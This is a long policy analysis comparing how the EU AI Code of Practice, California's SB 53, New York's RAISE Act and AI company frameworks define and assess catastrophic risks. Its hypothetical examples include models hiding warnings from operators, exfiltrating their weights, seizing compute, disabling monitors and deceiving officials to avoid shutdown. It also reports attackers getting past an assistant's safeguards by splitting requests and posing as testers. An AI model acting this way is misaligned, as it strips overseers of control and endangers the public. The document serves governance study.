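The CBRN definition covers accidents, although its second sentence is mainly about attackers. That sentence includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the potential impact, at any stage from designing weapons or materials to using them. The chapter's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, not a complete list, so a provider can't limit its assessment to malicious actors. The definition would cover a research agent that designed a dangerous organism without anyone recognising the danger.

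The Code defines loss of control by an outcome, then lists some possible origins: misalignment with human intent or values, self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, and building or improving AI autonomously. The risk "may emerge" from these, so other origins are possible. The definition would therefore cover both the faulty backup system that keeps restarting an agent and a user's deliberate release of a model to copy itself.

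Some misaligned models are harder to classify. The power-grid agent that hides warnings can still be switched off, but its operator can't reliably direct it. This counts as loss of control only if losing one of the three abilities is enough. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found a similar division in the literature. Some definitions of loss of control focus on losing the ability to direct or oversee the AI, and others on having no clear path to regaining control. The Code's wording is closer to the first group.

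The definition of cyber offence doesn't mention accidents, so it leaves out the accidentally overloaded transmission line. The provider would have to find that risk in the broad search, under major accidents or critical infrastructure. A model that attacks on its own initiative also fits the definition poorly, since it isn't "enabling" anyone else. But the Code tells signatories to interpret the chapter by its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. That favours covering such an attack under cyber offence, loss of control or both.

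In the Code's description of manipulation, the words "strategic" and "targeting" imply a purpose without specifying whose. They fit both a propagandist who uses a model to sway an election and a model that deceives officials to avoid being shut down. They don't easily fit a chatbot that misleads millions of people with invented facts.

### How the sources of risk bring in causes

The chapter gives a non-exhaustive list of 37 possible sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other conditions. An affordance is something a model's set-up lets it do, such as use tools or control a physical system. The propensities include "misalignment with human intent", and the other conditions include the number and motivation of malicious actors.

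The four versions of the power failure show how these sources combine.

| Cause of the blackout | Capability | Propensity | Affordance or other condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extortionist breaks into the control software | Offensive cyber | None needed | Motivated malicious actors |
| An agent overloads a line that nobody recorded as overdue for repair | Operating autonomously | None needed | Access to critical infrastructure |
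| An agent hides warnings | Evading human oversight | Misalignment with human intent | Access to critical infrastructure |
| Utilities rely on AI forecasts to thin out their reserves | Forecasting | None needed | Number of business users |

Because the sources can be combined, a provider doesn't have to classify a risk as either misuse or misalignment before assessing it. The list also includes sources that involve more than one model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that several of the listed sources, including adaptive learning, collusion and coordination failures between AI systems, closely match the problems that AI agents raise.

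One weakness is that the chapter explicitly requires providers to examine sources only for the risks they compile in the broad search. This step doesn't apply to the four specified risks, because they are already identified. A provider would consider their causes only later, when it writes scenarios and models how harm could occur. The chapter requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios, but not one for each cause. A provider could therefore consider only human attackers under cyber offence, although the AI Office might object that this was not state-of-the-art risk modelling.

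### Following cyber offence through the steps

METR, a non-profit that evaluates the dangerous capabilities of AI models, wrote the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* for an imaginary developer. The framework is based mainly on the Code's third draft, from March 2025, but its section on cyber offence also illustrates the steps in the final text.

**Identification.** Cyber offence is a specified risk, so the provider must include it.

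METR describes six scenarios in one harm domain, and they have several different causes. In one, an AI system finds weaknesses in power-grid networks and attacks several substations at once, causing outages of more than a week and at least $10 billion in damage. In another, a model helps a ransomware operation choose and break into its targets. Two others could involve misalignment. In the first, a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems, and in the second, a model takes over computing power to run unauthorised work.

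To analyse a risk, the provider gathers background information, such as past incidents and the abilities of rival models. It tests what its own model can do and tends to do, including through open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. It then works out how each scenario could lead to harm and estimates how likely and how severe that harm is, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". METR suggests public benchmarks for the testing but warns that it is unclear how their scores relate to real-world harm. The provider must keep monitoring the model after release.

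**Acceptance decision.** For each specified risk, the provider must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. METR's unacceptable tier covers models that can autonomously carry out attacks as sophisticated and large as those of nation states, for no more than human experts would cost. The provider adds a safety margin for problems such as weak tests and safeguards that fail. It may keep developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding or restricting the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

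The Code requires providers to define risk tiers by capability and lets them add propensities. Capability tiers work better for cyber offence than for loss of control, because two models with the same ability to evade oversight may differ greatly in their tendency to do so. For risks other than the four the Code specifies, providers can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

**Mitigation.** The chapter gives a single list of example safety measures for all risks, from filtering training data and vetting users to defending against a model that undermines its own safeguards. Separate security rules cover theft of the model's weights, including by insiders or by the model itself. The provider decides what each tier requires.

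METR's cyber safeguards are identity checks for users who want advanced hacking abilities, monitoring for criminal use, refusals and filters, and security for the weights. Most target human users. Weight security could also hinder a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere, but METR lists nothing under cyber offence specifically to stop a model from taking over computing power. METR presents these measures only as minimal examples, and its separate section on loss of control could cover part of the problem. A real provider could still leave a similar mismatch between its scenarios and its safeguards. The chapter doesn't explicitly require each scenario to have its own safeguard, although the provider must justify to the AI Office why the risk is acceptable.

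At a minimum, a provider must complete the full process before it puts a model on the market. During development, it can run lighter tests at points it chooses and do more if the results call for it. This timing suits misuse by customers better than misalignment, which can do harm during internal deployment. The Code lets providers reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

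### From the AI Act to the final text

The mixture of causes and harm domains goes back to the AI Act. *Recital 110*, which the European Commission reproduces on its website, lists what systemic risk may include. It begins with major accidents and disruption of critical sectors. It then turns to concerns identified by international approaches, starting with "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", followed by CBRN, cyber, self-replication, bias, disinformation and several others.

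The EU Code of Practice treats unintended control problems as the specified risk of loss of control, and lists self-replication as one possible origin. CBRN and cyber risks are also specified. Misuse has no entry of its own but appears within the other risks. Major accidents, bias and privacy fall under the broad search for risks.

In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) wrote that measures might need to distinguish between intentional and unintentional risks, including misalignment. The final Safety and Security chapter largely leaves that distinction to the provider, and its main steps are the same for both kinds of risk.

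The broad search changed more. The third draft had a compulsory list of "selected" risks and an optional list of others. Providers had to consider a risk on the optional list if it was reasonably foreseeable, but had to select it for further assessment only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, objected that this made assessing fundamental-rights risks optional. According to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the drafters' reason was that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, could address these risks better.

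CDT replied that those laws leave gaps. Most of the AI Act's other duties apply to finished AI systems rather than to the models inside them. The risk-assessment duties in the Digital Services Act (DSA) apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. CDT also argued that some risks to rights do grow with capability, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. CDT's open letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) also objected to making measures on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary.

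The final text partly addresses these objections. It now requires providers to carry out the broad search, and its examples of risks include discrimination, privacy, both kinds of abusive image and the environment, which CDT had found missing from the third draft. But providers still only have to treat a risk as systemic if it is specific to high-impact capabilities.

The chairs and vice-chairs defend that condition as the core of the AI Act's definition. Their statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, urges the Commission to make clear that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They also acknowledge that the chapter involved difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. Their position has a practical advantage, because a provider that had to analyse every harm linked to a popular chatbot would have less time for the most dangerous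 ones.

The condition may nevertheless exclude some serious errors. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) gives the example of invented facts. The Code lists a tendency to produce them as a source of risk, but newer models generally do so less often. One study the paper cites found rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. This makes it hard to show that the risk is specific to the most advanced models. The paper suggests that the risk might still qualify because better models may make false statements more convincing, so that people are more likely to act on them. It calls this "a narrow road" to recognition under the Act.

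A similar argument is stronger for the power grid. An operator would probably let only a very capable agent control power routing, so a rare mistake by that agent could do damage that a weaker one would never have the chance to do. The risk would then depend on high capability, even though the agent made fewer errors than a weaker one.

### Who has signed, and what the Commission can enforce

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI but not counting xAI. Many of the 21 are smaller companies that the Safety and Security chapter may never affect. Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are also absent from the list. Signing does not guarantee compliance, since the chapter states that even adherence to the Code is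 not conclusive evidence of it.

According to 高, besides evaluating models and imposing fines, the AI Office has since August 2026 been able to demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act and order corrective measures under Article 93. It has also opened channels for public complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

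The AI Office may not have enough staff to check that work closely, so it may find it difficult to notice when a provider has left a cause out of its scenarios. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. The chairs had called for 100 in the AI Safety unit.

The July 2025 text still applies, and no revision of its four specified risks appears to have come out by early December 2026. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, has discussed risk forecasting and scenarios for harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gave guidance on who within a company should be responsible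 for managing systemic risk. The Code's chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027.

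## How does California's SB 53 sort the risks?

The EU Code requires providers to search widely for risks before deciding which ones are systemic, but SB 53 requires no such search. A large developer's framework must address "catastrophic risk", which the statute limits to harm above a set size that involves a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

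The legislature's findings, which open the enacted text reproduced by AGORA, mention catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", but the law's definition of catastrophic risk uses neither term.

### How much harm, and from what

The definition starts with a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to the harm, so the model need not be the only cause. The statute doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material", so each developer has to judge which risks qualify. The list presumably includes "storage" because someone could steal the weights of a model that its developer had never released.

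The harm must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. An attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 31 would count, because the total is 51. OpenAI's framework deals with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so California's definition covers much smaller disasters.

Under this rule, property can be tangible or intangible. The property damage from a blackout would still be hard to value. Burnt transformers and spoiled food are clearly damaged property, but a court might not count lost sales and wages, which make up much of the cost of a long outage.

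The harm must also arise from a single incident. Suppose a criminal uses a model to attack 200 companies over a year and each loses $10 million. The losses total $2 billion, twice the threshold, but a developer could argue that these are 200 separate incidents, each far below it. That argument would be much weaker if the criminal used the model to attack all 200 companies in one night through a shared software supplier.

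### Which conduct is misuse and which is misalignment

| Listed conduct | Misuse | Accident | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | Fits | Hard to fit | Hard to fit |
| Cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight | Fits if a person starts it and leaves the model to it | Hard to fit | Fits |
| Evading the control of the developer or user | Can fit | Hard to fit | Fits |

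The weapons clause mainly covers misuse, because it applies when a model assists someone, and people who make weapons usually mean to. A research agent that designed a dangerous organism by mistake would not clearly have helped create a weapon. The EU's definition of CBRN risk, by contrast, explicitly includes accidents. A misaligned model that built a weapon without human help would also fit the weapons clause poorly, although its use of the weapon might count as murder under the crime clause.

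The crime clause can cover either misuse or misalignment. A criminal might tell an agent to extort money from a hospital and leave it running, or a model might start the same attack to get resources for its own goals. A developer doesn't have to decide whether the person or the model had the bad intent for the risk to count, which is useful because investigators may never find out.

The clause covers cyberattacks and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Several of these crimes depend on a person's state of mind, and the statute doesn't explain how to apply that test to a model. If an agent cut off a hospital's power without any sign that it could foresee deaths, the nearest human crime might be manslaughter, which the clause doesn't list.

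The evasion clause mostly concerns misalignment. The power-grid agent that hides warnings arguably evades its operator's control, even though the operator can still switch it off. But the clause can also cover misuse. If a user strips out a model's safeguards and tells it to copy itself out of reach, the model obeys the user but evades the developer, and the clause applies when a model evades either one.

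California's law requires that the model itself evade control. If a faulty backup system kept restarting an agent, that would be a loss of control under the EU's definition, which depends on the outcome, but probably not a catastrophic risk in California. SB 53 also has no clause for large-scale manipulation, though a model that defrauded people of their money would be committing theft by false pretense. Automated AI research isn't listed either, so it counts only where it could lead to one of the three kinds of conduct.

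### What the definition excludes

The statute removes four things from the definition:

- **Public information.** A model's output doesn't count if the same information is available in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A textbook can therefore take an answer out of the definition, but a rival's chatbot can't.
- **Lawful activity of the federal government.** This would cover a lawful military cyber operation. There is no matching exclusion for foreign governments or for other American states.
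- **Harm in combination with other software,** if the model did not materially contribute. This adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.
- **Lost share value.** If a hack wiped $5 billion off a company's market price and destroyed $200 million of its property, only the $200 million would count.

The exclusion for public information could be the most disputed in practice. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that September, traces the bill's scope to advice that lawmakers should focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what existing technology such as search engines already creates. For example, the committee says a search engine can lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a model can combine that information and guide the person through making one. On that view,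 instructions that a model assembles from scattered public papers would still count, because nobody has published them in that form.

A separate provision also switches the law off where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a frontier developer.

### How "dangerous capabilities" became part of the definition

SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, would have required safety testing, shutdown capabilities and outside audits. It also counted a cyberattack on critical infrastructure as a critical harm if a model had supplied precise instructions for the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

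In July 2025, SB 53 defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of large-scale harm "involving a dangerous capability" and listed the dangerous capabilities in a second definition, according to the committee's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025). By 2 September, the casualty threshold had fallen from 100 people to 50, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025). Amendments of 5 September then moved the list of capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk.

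| | July 2025 version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Kind of event | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Single incident |
| Cyberattack | Model can "conduct or assist in" one | Model carries one out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with "limited human intervention" | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
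| What the developer must describe | Tests for risks from malfunctions, misuse and evasion of control | Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
| Assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |

The July list covered what a model was capable of doing, but the merged list in the enacted law covers what a model does in the incident that causes the harm. Developers must still set thresholds for capabilities, so they have to work out which capabilities each kind of conduct would require.

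The enacted text also omits the earlier duty to test separately for malfunctions, misuse and evasion. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still wrote in its September analysis that a framework would explain whether risks "arise from misuse or model evasion", but the enacted text does not require this. A developer can therefore comply without dividing its risks by cause.

The committee lists the merged definition among changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. One opponent, the industry group Chamber of Progress, had called the definition vague and evasion of human control, in particular, highly abstract. The merged definition still includes evasion. The largest cut was to cyberattacks, where the changes removed "assist in" and added the condition about human oversight.

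### Does a cyberattack count if people supervise it?

That condition applies to cyberattacks as well as to the other crimes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) summarises the clause as "autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks", and the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* refers to an "autonomous cyberattack". If this reading is right, the definition excludes an attack that people direct closely with a model's help, however much damage it does.

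Six weeks after Newsom signed the law, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a case that showed how hard the line is to draw. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking requests and posing as security testers.

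In a hacking campaign reported by Anthropic, AI did 80–90% of the work and a human operator stepped in only at critical decision points, according to TechTalks' *How Anthropic discovered and blocked an AI-orchestrated cyber attack* (2025). Few of the intrusions succeeded. Winsome Marketing's *Anthropic Claims "90% Autonomous" AI Hacking Campaign* quotes Anthropic's count of four to six critical decision points and reports that outside security researchers doubted that the hackers could get so much more from AI than other users do.

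The campaign fell far below SB 53's harm threshold. But if another group divided the work in the same way, attacked hospital networks and killed 60 people, whether the attack met the definition would depend on how a court read the oversight condition.

One reading would include the attack. On this reading, the "conduct" is what the model does, and nobody was watching while it scanned the networks and broke in. A handful of approvals across the campaign might not amount to meaningful oversight. SB 53 also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and the legislature named AI-enabled hacking in its findings. The committee explained the clause by referring to models that operate with "minimal or no human prompting", which fits the espionage campaign well.

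A broader version of this argument is that oversight is meaningful only if it restrains the model, so a criminal's supervision never counts. That would close the gap completely, but the condition would then exclude almost no attacks, not even one that a hacker directed keystroke by keystroke.

The other reading would exclude the hospital attack. The condition lists oversight, intervention and supervision as alternatives, so any one of them, if meaningful, excludes an attack. The people in the espionage campaign made the decisions at the critical points, which were arguably the most meaningful ones in the operation. The drafting history also supports this reading. The July version used a standard of "limited human intervention" for other crimes, and four to six interventions would be a fair example of that. The legislature replaced that standard with a stricter one, and courts often take such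 a deletion as evidence that lawmakers did not want the broader rule.

The clause's text and history seem to support the narrower reading, but the result is uncertain because the law is to be construed liberally. If a skilled hacker used a model only as an assistant, asking it for code and running each step by hand, the attack would very probably fall outside the definition on any reading that gives the condition some effect.

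The gap may matter less when a developer tests its models than when a court reviews an attack afterward. SB 53 concerns foreseeable risks, and a model that can do 80–90% of a campaign under light supervision could probably do serious damage for a less careful attacker who didn't supervise it at all. The developer would have to assess that possibility. The gap is widest for a model that can find flaws in a power grid's control software for an expert team but can't carry out an attack alone, because no other clause fits it. For biological weapons, expert-level assistance is enough, so SB 53 covers a model that helps a person make a pathogen but probably not one that helps the same person shut down a hospital.

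### What developers must do about these risks

A large developer's framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets and assesses its capability thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. The company must comply with its framework, including any safeguards it promises there, so Americans for Responsible Innovation slightly overstates the problem when it objects that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found. But a company can promise very little, and it can withdraw a promise by changing the framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU Code, by contrast, requires a provider to act on a risk it judges unacceptable.

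The framework must separately describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including risks from "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". This is the only required item in the framework that mentions misbehaviour by a model, and it applies even to models the developer never plans to release. The developer must also review its assessments and safeguards before it uses a model extensively inside the company.

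The duty still depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. If a coding agent turned off its own monitor, the duty would apply only if the developer could also foresee this leading to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The agent's conduct would fall under the evasion clause, since an agent that gets around its developer's oversight is evading the developer's control. Linking that conduct to the harm could be harder. For example, Anthropic's misalignment threshold covers a model that tampers with the training of its successors, but the damage might come years later, in an incident involving a different model.

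A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The committee supported these reports because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release. The statute exempts the reports from the state's public records law, so the public can't see them.

The statute expressly lets the Office share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it has no similar provision for the internal-use summaries. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticise state laws that restrict such sharing. They argue that assessments of unreleased models may be the most likely source of information that matters for national security.

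### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act originally used its own concept of "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but later amendments replaced this approach. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The doubt about supervised cyberattacks therefore applies in New York too. The laws differ mainly in timing and administration. New York has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial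 Services, which might be able to clarify how the law applies. California's legislature removed a comparable power from SB 53 that would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers.

### Enforcement, amendments and federal law

Only California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties under SB 53, and the September amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law. In February 2026, critics alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by failing to follow its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, the policy group that sponsored SB 53, criticizing OpenAI for defending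 itself by calling its criteria ambiguous. The Attorney General does not appear to have brought a public case by early December 2026. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that state officials concluded the break-in at Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

The definition of catastrophic risk appears unchanged since the law took effect. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but the statute limits this review to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". No agency has a duty to review the oversight condition. Newsom's executive order of September 2026 asked for proposals on wider incident reporting, due on 16 November according to Moses. California has also passed two laws on AI auditing, but neither requires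 a developer to undergo an audit.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. The Office of Emergency Services can also designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to California's, and developers could then follow that standard instead. They would still need a framework, because this option covers only incident reports.

The White House has tried to limit state AI laws by executive order, through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Moses lists California's laws among the targets of the department's AI Litigation Task Force. An executive order does not by itself repeal a state statute, so the immediate threat to SB 53 is a court ruling or an act of Congress. In November 2026, Singer, Bateman and colleagues wrote that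 the federal government was still working out how to regulate frontier AI, and suggested that California's experience could inform federal policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns against simply copying SB 53 into federal law, partly because Congress can take years to correct a definition that no longer works.

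## Do the categories match when one company must satisfy all of them?

The developers' own frameworks, the EU Code and SB 53 have overlapping categories, but chemical and biological weapons are the only risk that all five documents in the table below require a company to assess.

The company columns refer to the voluntary frameworks. "Required" means the company must assess the risk under that document. "Exploratory" means the document names the risk but treats it as provisional or a subject for research. "Absent" means the risk has no category of its own.

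| Risk | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Nuclear and radiological | Required | Exploratory | Absent | Required | Required |
| Cyber | Required | Required | Absent | Required | Required if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Harmful manipulation | Exploratory | Absent | Absent | Required | Absent |
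| Loss of control | Required, in the lower tier | Exploratory | Required, as sabotage by misaligned systems | Required | Required, as evasion of control |
| Automated AI research | Required | Required | Required | Absent, but a possible origin of loss of control | Absent |

Only the companies give automated AI research a category of its own, and only the Code requires an assessment of manipulation.

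Two documents may share a category but require different evidence. The Code calls for measurable risk tiers. The Future of Life Institute compared the companies' 2025 frameworks with the Code and found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds were mostly qualitative, with no clear link to particular tests. xAI set numerical thresholds. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on an honesty test. But xAI did not connect either number to a specific threat or safeguard. A company whose framework already includes the Code's categories may therefore still need to do new work to satisfy the EU.

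### How large a disaster has to be

The documents also differ on how much harm makes a risk catastrophic. Google and the Code give no number, and the other three set very different minimums, as some hypothetical disasters show.

| Disaster | SB 53: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: existential threats or destabilised global systems |
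|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals leave an agent to attack hospital networks, and 80 patients die | Counts | Too small | Too small |
| Criminals leave an agent to attack a national power grid, and 3,000 people die | Counts | Counts | Probably too small |
| A terrorist makes a pathogen with a model's expert-level help, and millions die | Counts | Counts | Counts |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance framework it published in May 2026, comes close to California's floor. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. Unlike SB 53, it does not count serious injuries toward the total. However, the framework introduces these figures with "including", so OpenAI may not intend them as a limit.

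OpenAI lowered the minimum level of harm without lowering its capability thresholds. In the compliance framework, Tier 2 for cyber offence and for biological and chemical threats closely follows the High thresholds of the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 3 follows the Critical ones. A model would fall short of Tier 2 if it could automate well-known attacks on badly defended clinics but could not beat reasonably hardened targets or find new flaws, even though such attacks could kill 50 people.

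The same thresholds could still suit both floors if the abilities needed to kill dozens are also enough to kill thousands. That is plausible for a contagious pathogen, which spreads on its own, but less so for cyberattacks, where the damage depends on how many targets the attacker can reach and how well they are defended.

### One compliance framework for two laws

OpenAI's compliance framework is the one SB 53 requires in California, but in the EU it is only the public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework. OpenAI uses the term "systemic risk" there for the risks under both laws, and adopts the Code's four specified risks as its categories.

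Unlike SB 53, OpenAI's cyber category doesn't require that a model act without meaningful human oversight, so it includes a model that helps a skilled hacker who supervises every step.

OpenAI's definition of loss of control combines the core of the Code's definition with SB 53's evasion clause and list of crimes. The faulty backup system that keeps restarting an agent probably falls outside SB 53, but it fits OpenAI's definition because people can't reliably shut the agent down.

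The crimes fit OpenAI's loss-of-control category less well. If a criminal tells an agent to extort money from a hospital and leaves it running, the agent is doing what its user wants, but OpenAI would still classify the extortion as loss of control. The tiers for that category measure autonomy together with the ability to deceive and avoid detection. At Tier 2, a model does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of its written reasoning. The extortion agent would need the autonomy but might not need to deceive its developer.

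OpenAI calls its whole approach to manipulation exploratory. It says the same of its loss-of-control tiers, except where they concern AI self-improvement. The CBRN tiers have a less obvious gap, because the upper two describe only biological and chemical threats, not nuclear or radiological ones. OpenAI's reason, as in the Preparedness Framework, is that much of the necessary knowledge is secret. The Code requires tiers for CBRN as a whole, so OpenAI would have to show the AI Office that this treatment is adequate.

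Anthropic has a similar arrangement. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and was the first major AI company to set out how it plans to comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its announcement listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, and "AI sabotage and loss of control", so the framework covers cyber, nuclear and radiological risks, for which the Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold.

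Anthropic's policy has no category called loss of control. Its nearest threshold concerns sabotage that could lead to a global catastrophe, so a faulty backup system would not meet it. *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a June 2026 proposal to governments, does use the term. It would require companies to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, a far lower threshold than global catastrophe.

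The proposal also lists different risks from Anthropic's other documents: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. It recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's. Anthropic considers cyberattacks serious enough to justify legal duties for every large developer, but its own policy sets no cyber threshold. This may be because the proposal and the policy have different severity floors.

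METR's example framework for an imaginary developer roughly shows how much California's SB 53 adds to a framework written for the EU Code. METR based its August 2025 version mainly on the Code. In November 2025 it published a revision that also drew on SB 53, and marked which passages came from the Code, from SB 53 or from neither. The revision kept the Code's four risks and their definitions, and its additions include a section on the internal-use risk reports that SB 53 requires. METR warns that its example may not fully comply with either text, but the revision suggests that a company can meet most of California's requirements without a second set of categories.

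### Harmful manipulation

Google counts manipulation as misuse and gives it one exploratory level. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, and three months later the Code made manipulation a specified risk. California's SB 53 has no clause for it. A company that followed only its own policy and SB 53 could ignore a model that ran a foreign influence campaign, unless the campaign also involved something like fraud.

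OpenAI covers manipulation in its compliance framework, but in less detail than the other three risks. It estimates the probability and severity of harm from CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but says its approach to manipulation is still at an early stage. The Code requires measurable tiers for each specified risk. OpenAI has published none for manipulation, though its unpublished EU framework may contain some. It argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation risks better than testing before release.

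Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it announced its compliance framework in December 2025. By September 2026 the framework had two tiers for manipulation, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps of an influence campaign that normally needs several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

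To test for this, Anthropic gave a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training control of accounts on simulated social media platforms and told it to run campaigns lasting several weeks. In one scenario the model tried to depress turnout for a candidate, and in the other to inflame divisions between demographic groups. Anthropic had the simulation ban accounts and limit activity to test whether the model could adapt. At the highest difficulty, the model's median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 24 and 23.5 for the earlier Mythos 5.

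Those scores fell within the range for Tier 2, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The model scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish abilities near the threshold. In addition, Claude simulated the targets, whereas the tier depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model and whether their new beliefs last.

Anthropic's result supports part of OpenAI's argument. A test before release can measure how well a model runs a campaign, but Anthropic's test could not establish whether the model would persuade anyone. Monitoring after release can detect real effects, but it starts only when people may already be targets, and it does not help if someone runs a stolen copy of the model elsewhere. The Code's requirement to assess manipulation before release is therefore useful even though the tests are immature.

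The Code is probably the main reason that OpenAI and Anthropic cover manipulation in their compliance frameworks, since neither has a threshold for it in its own policy. Anthropic also left manipulation out of the proposal to governments.

Because OpenAI uses one document for both laws, it is also unclear whether California could enforce a promise about manipulation. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its framework, and OpenAI's framework includes manipulation. But the statute requires that framework to address catastrophic risk, and OpenAI says that for California's purposes the document covers catastrophic risks as the state defines them. OpenAI could argue that the manipulation passages serve only the EU. No court appears to have considered this question.

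### What companies have to do twice

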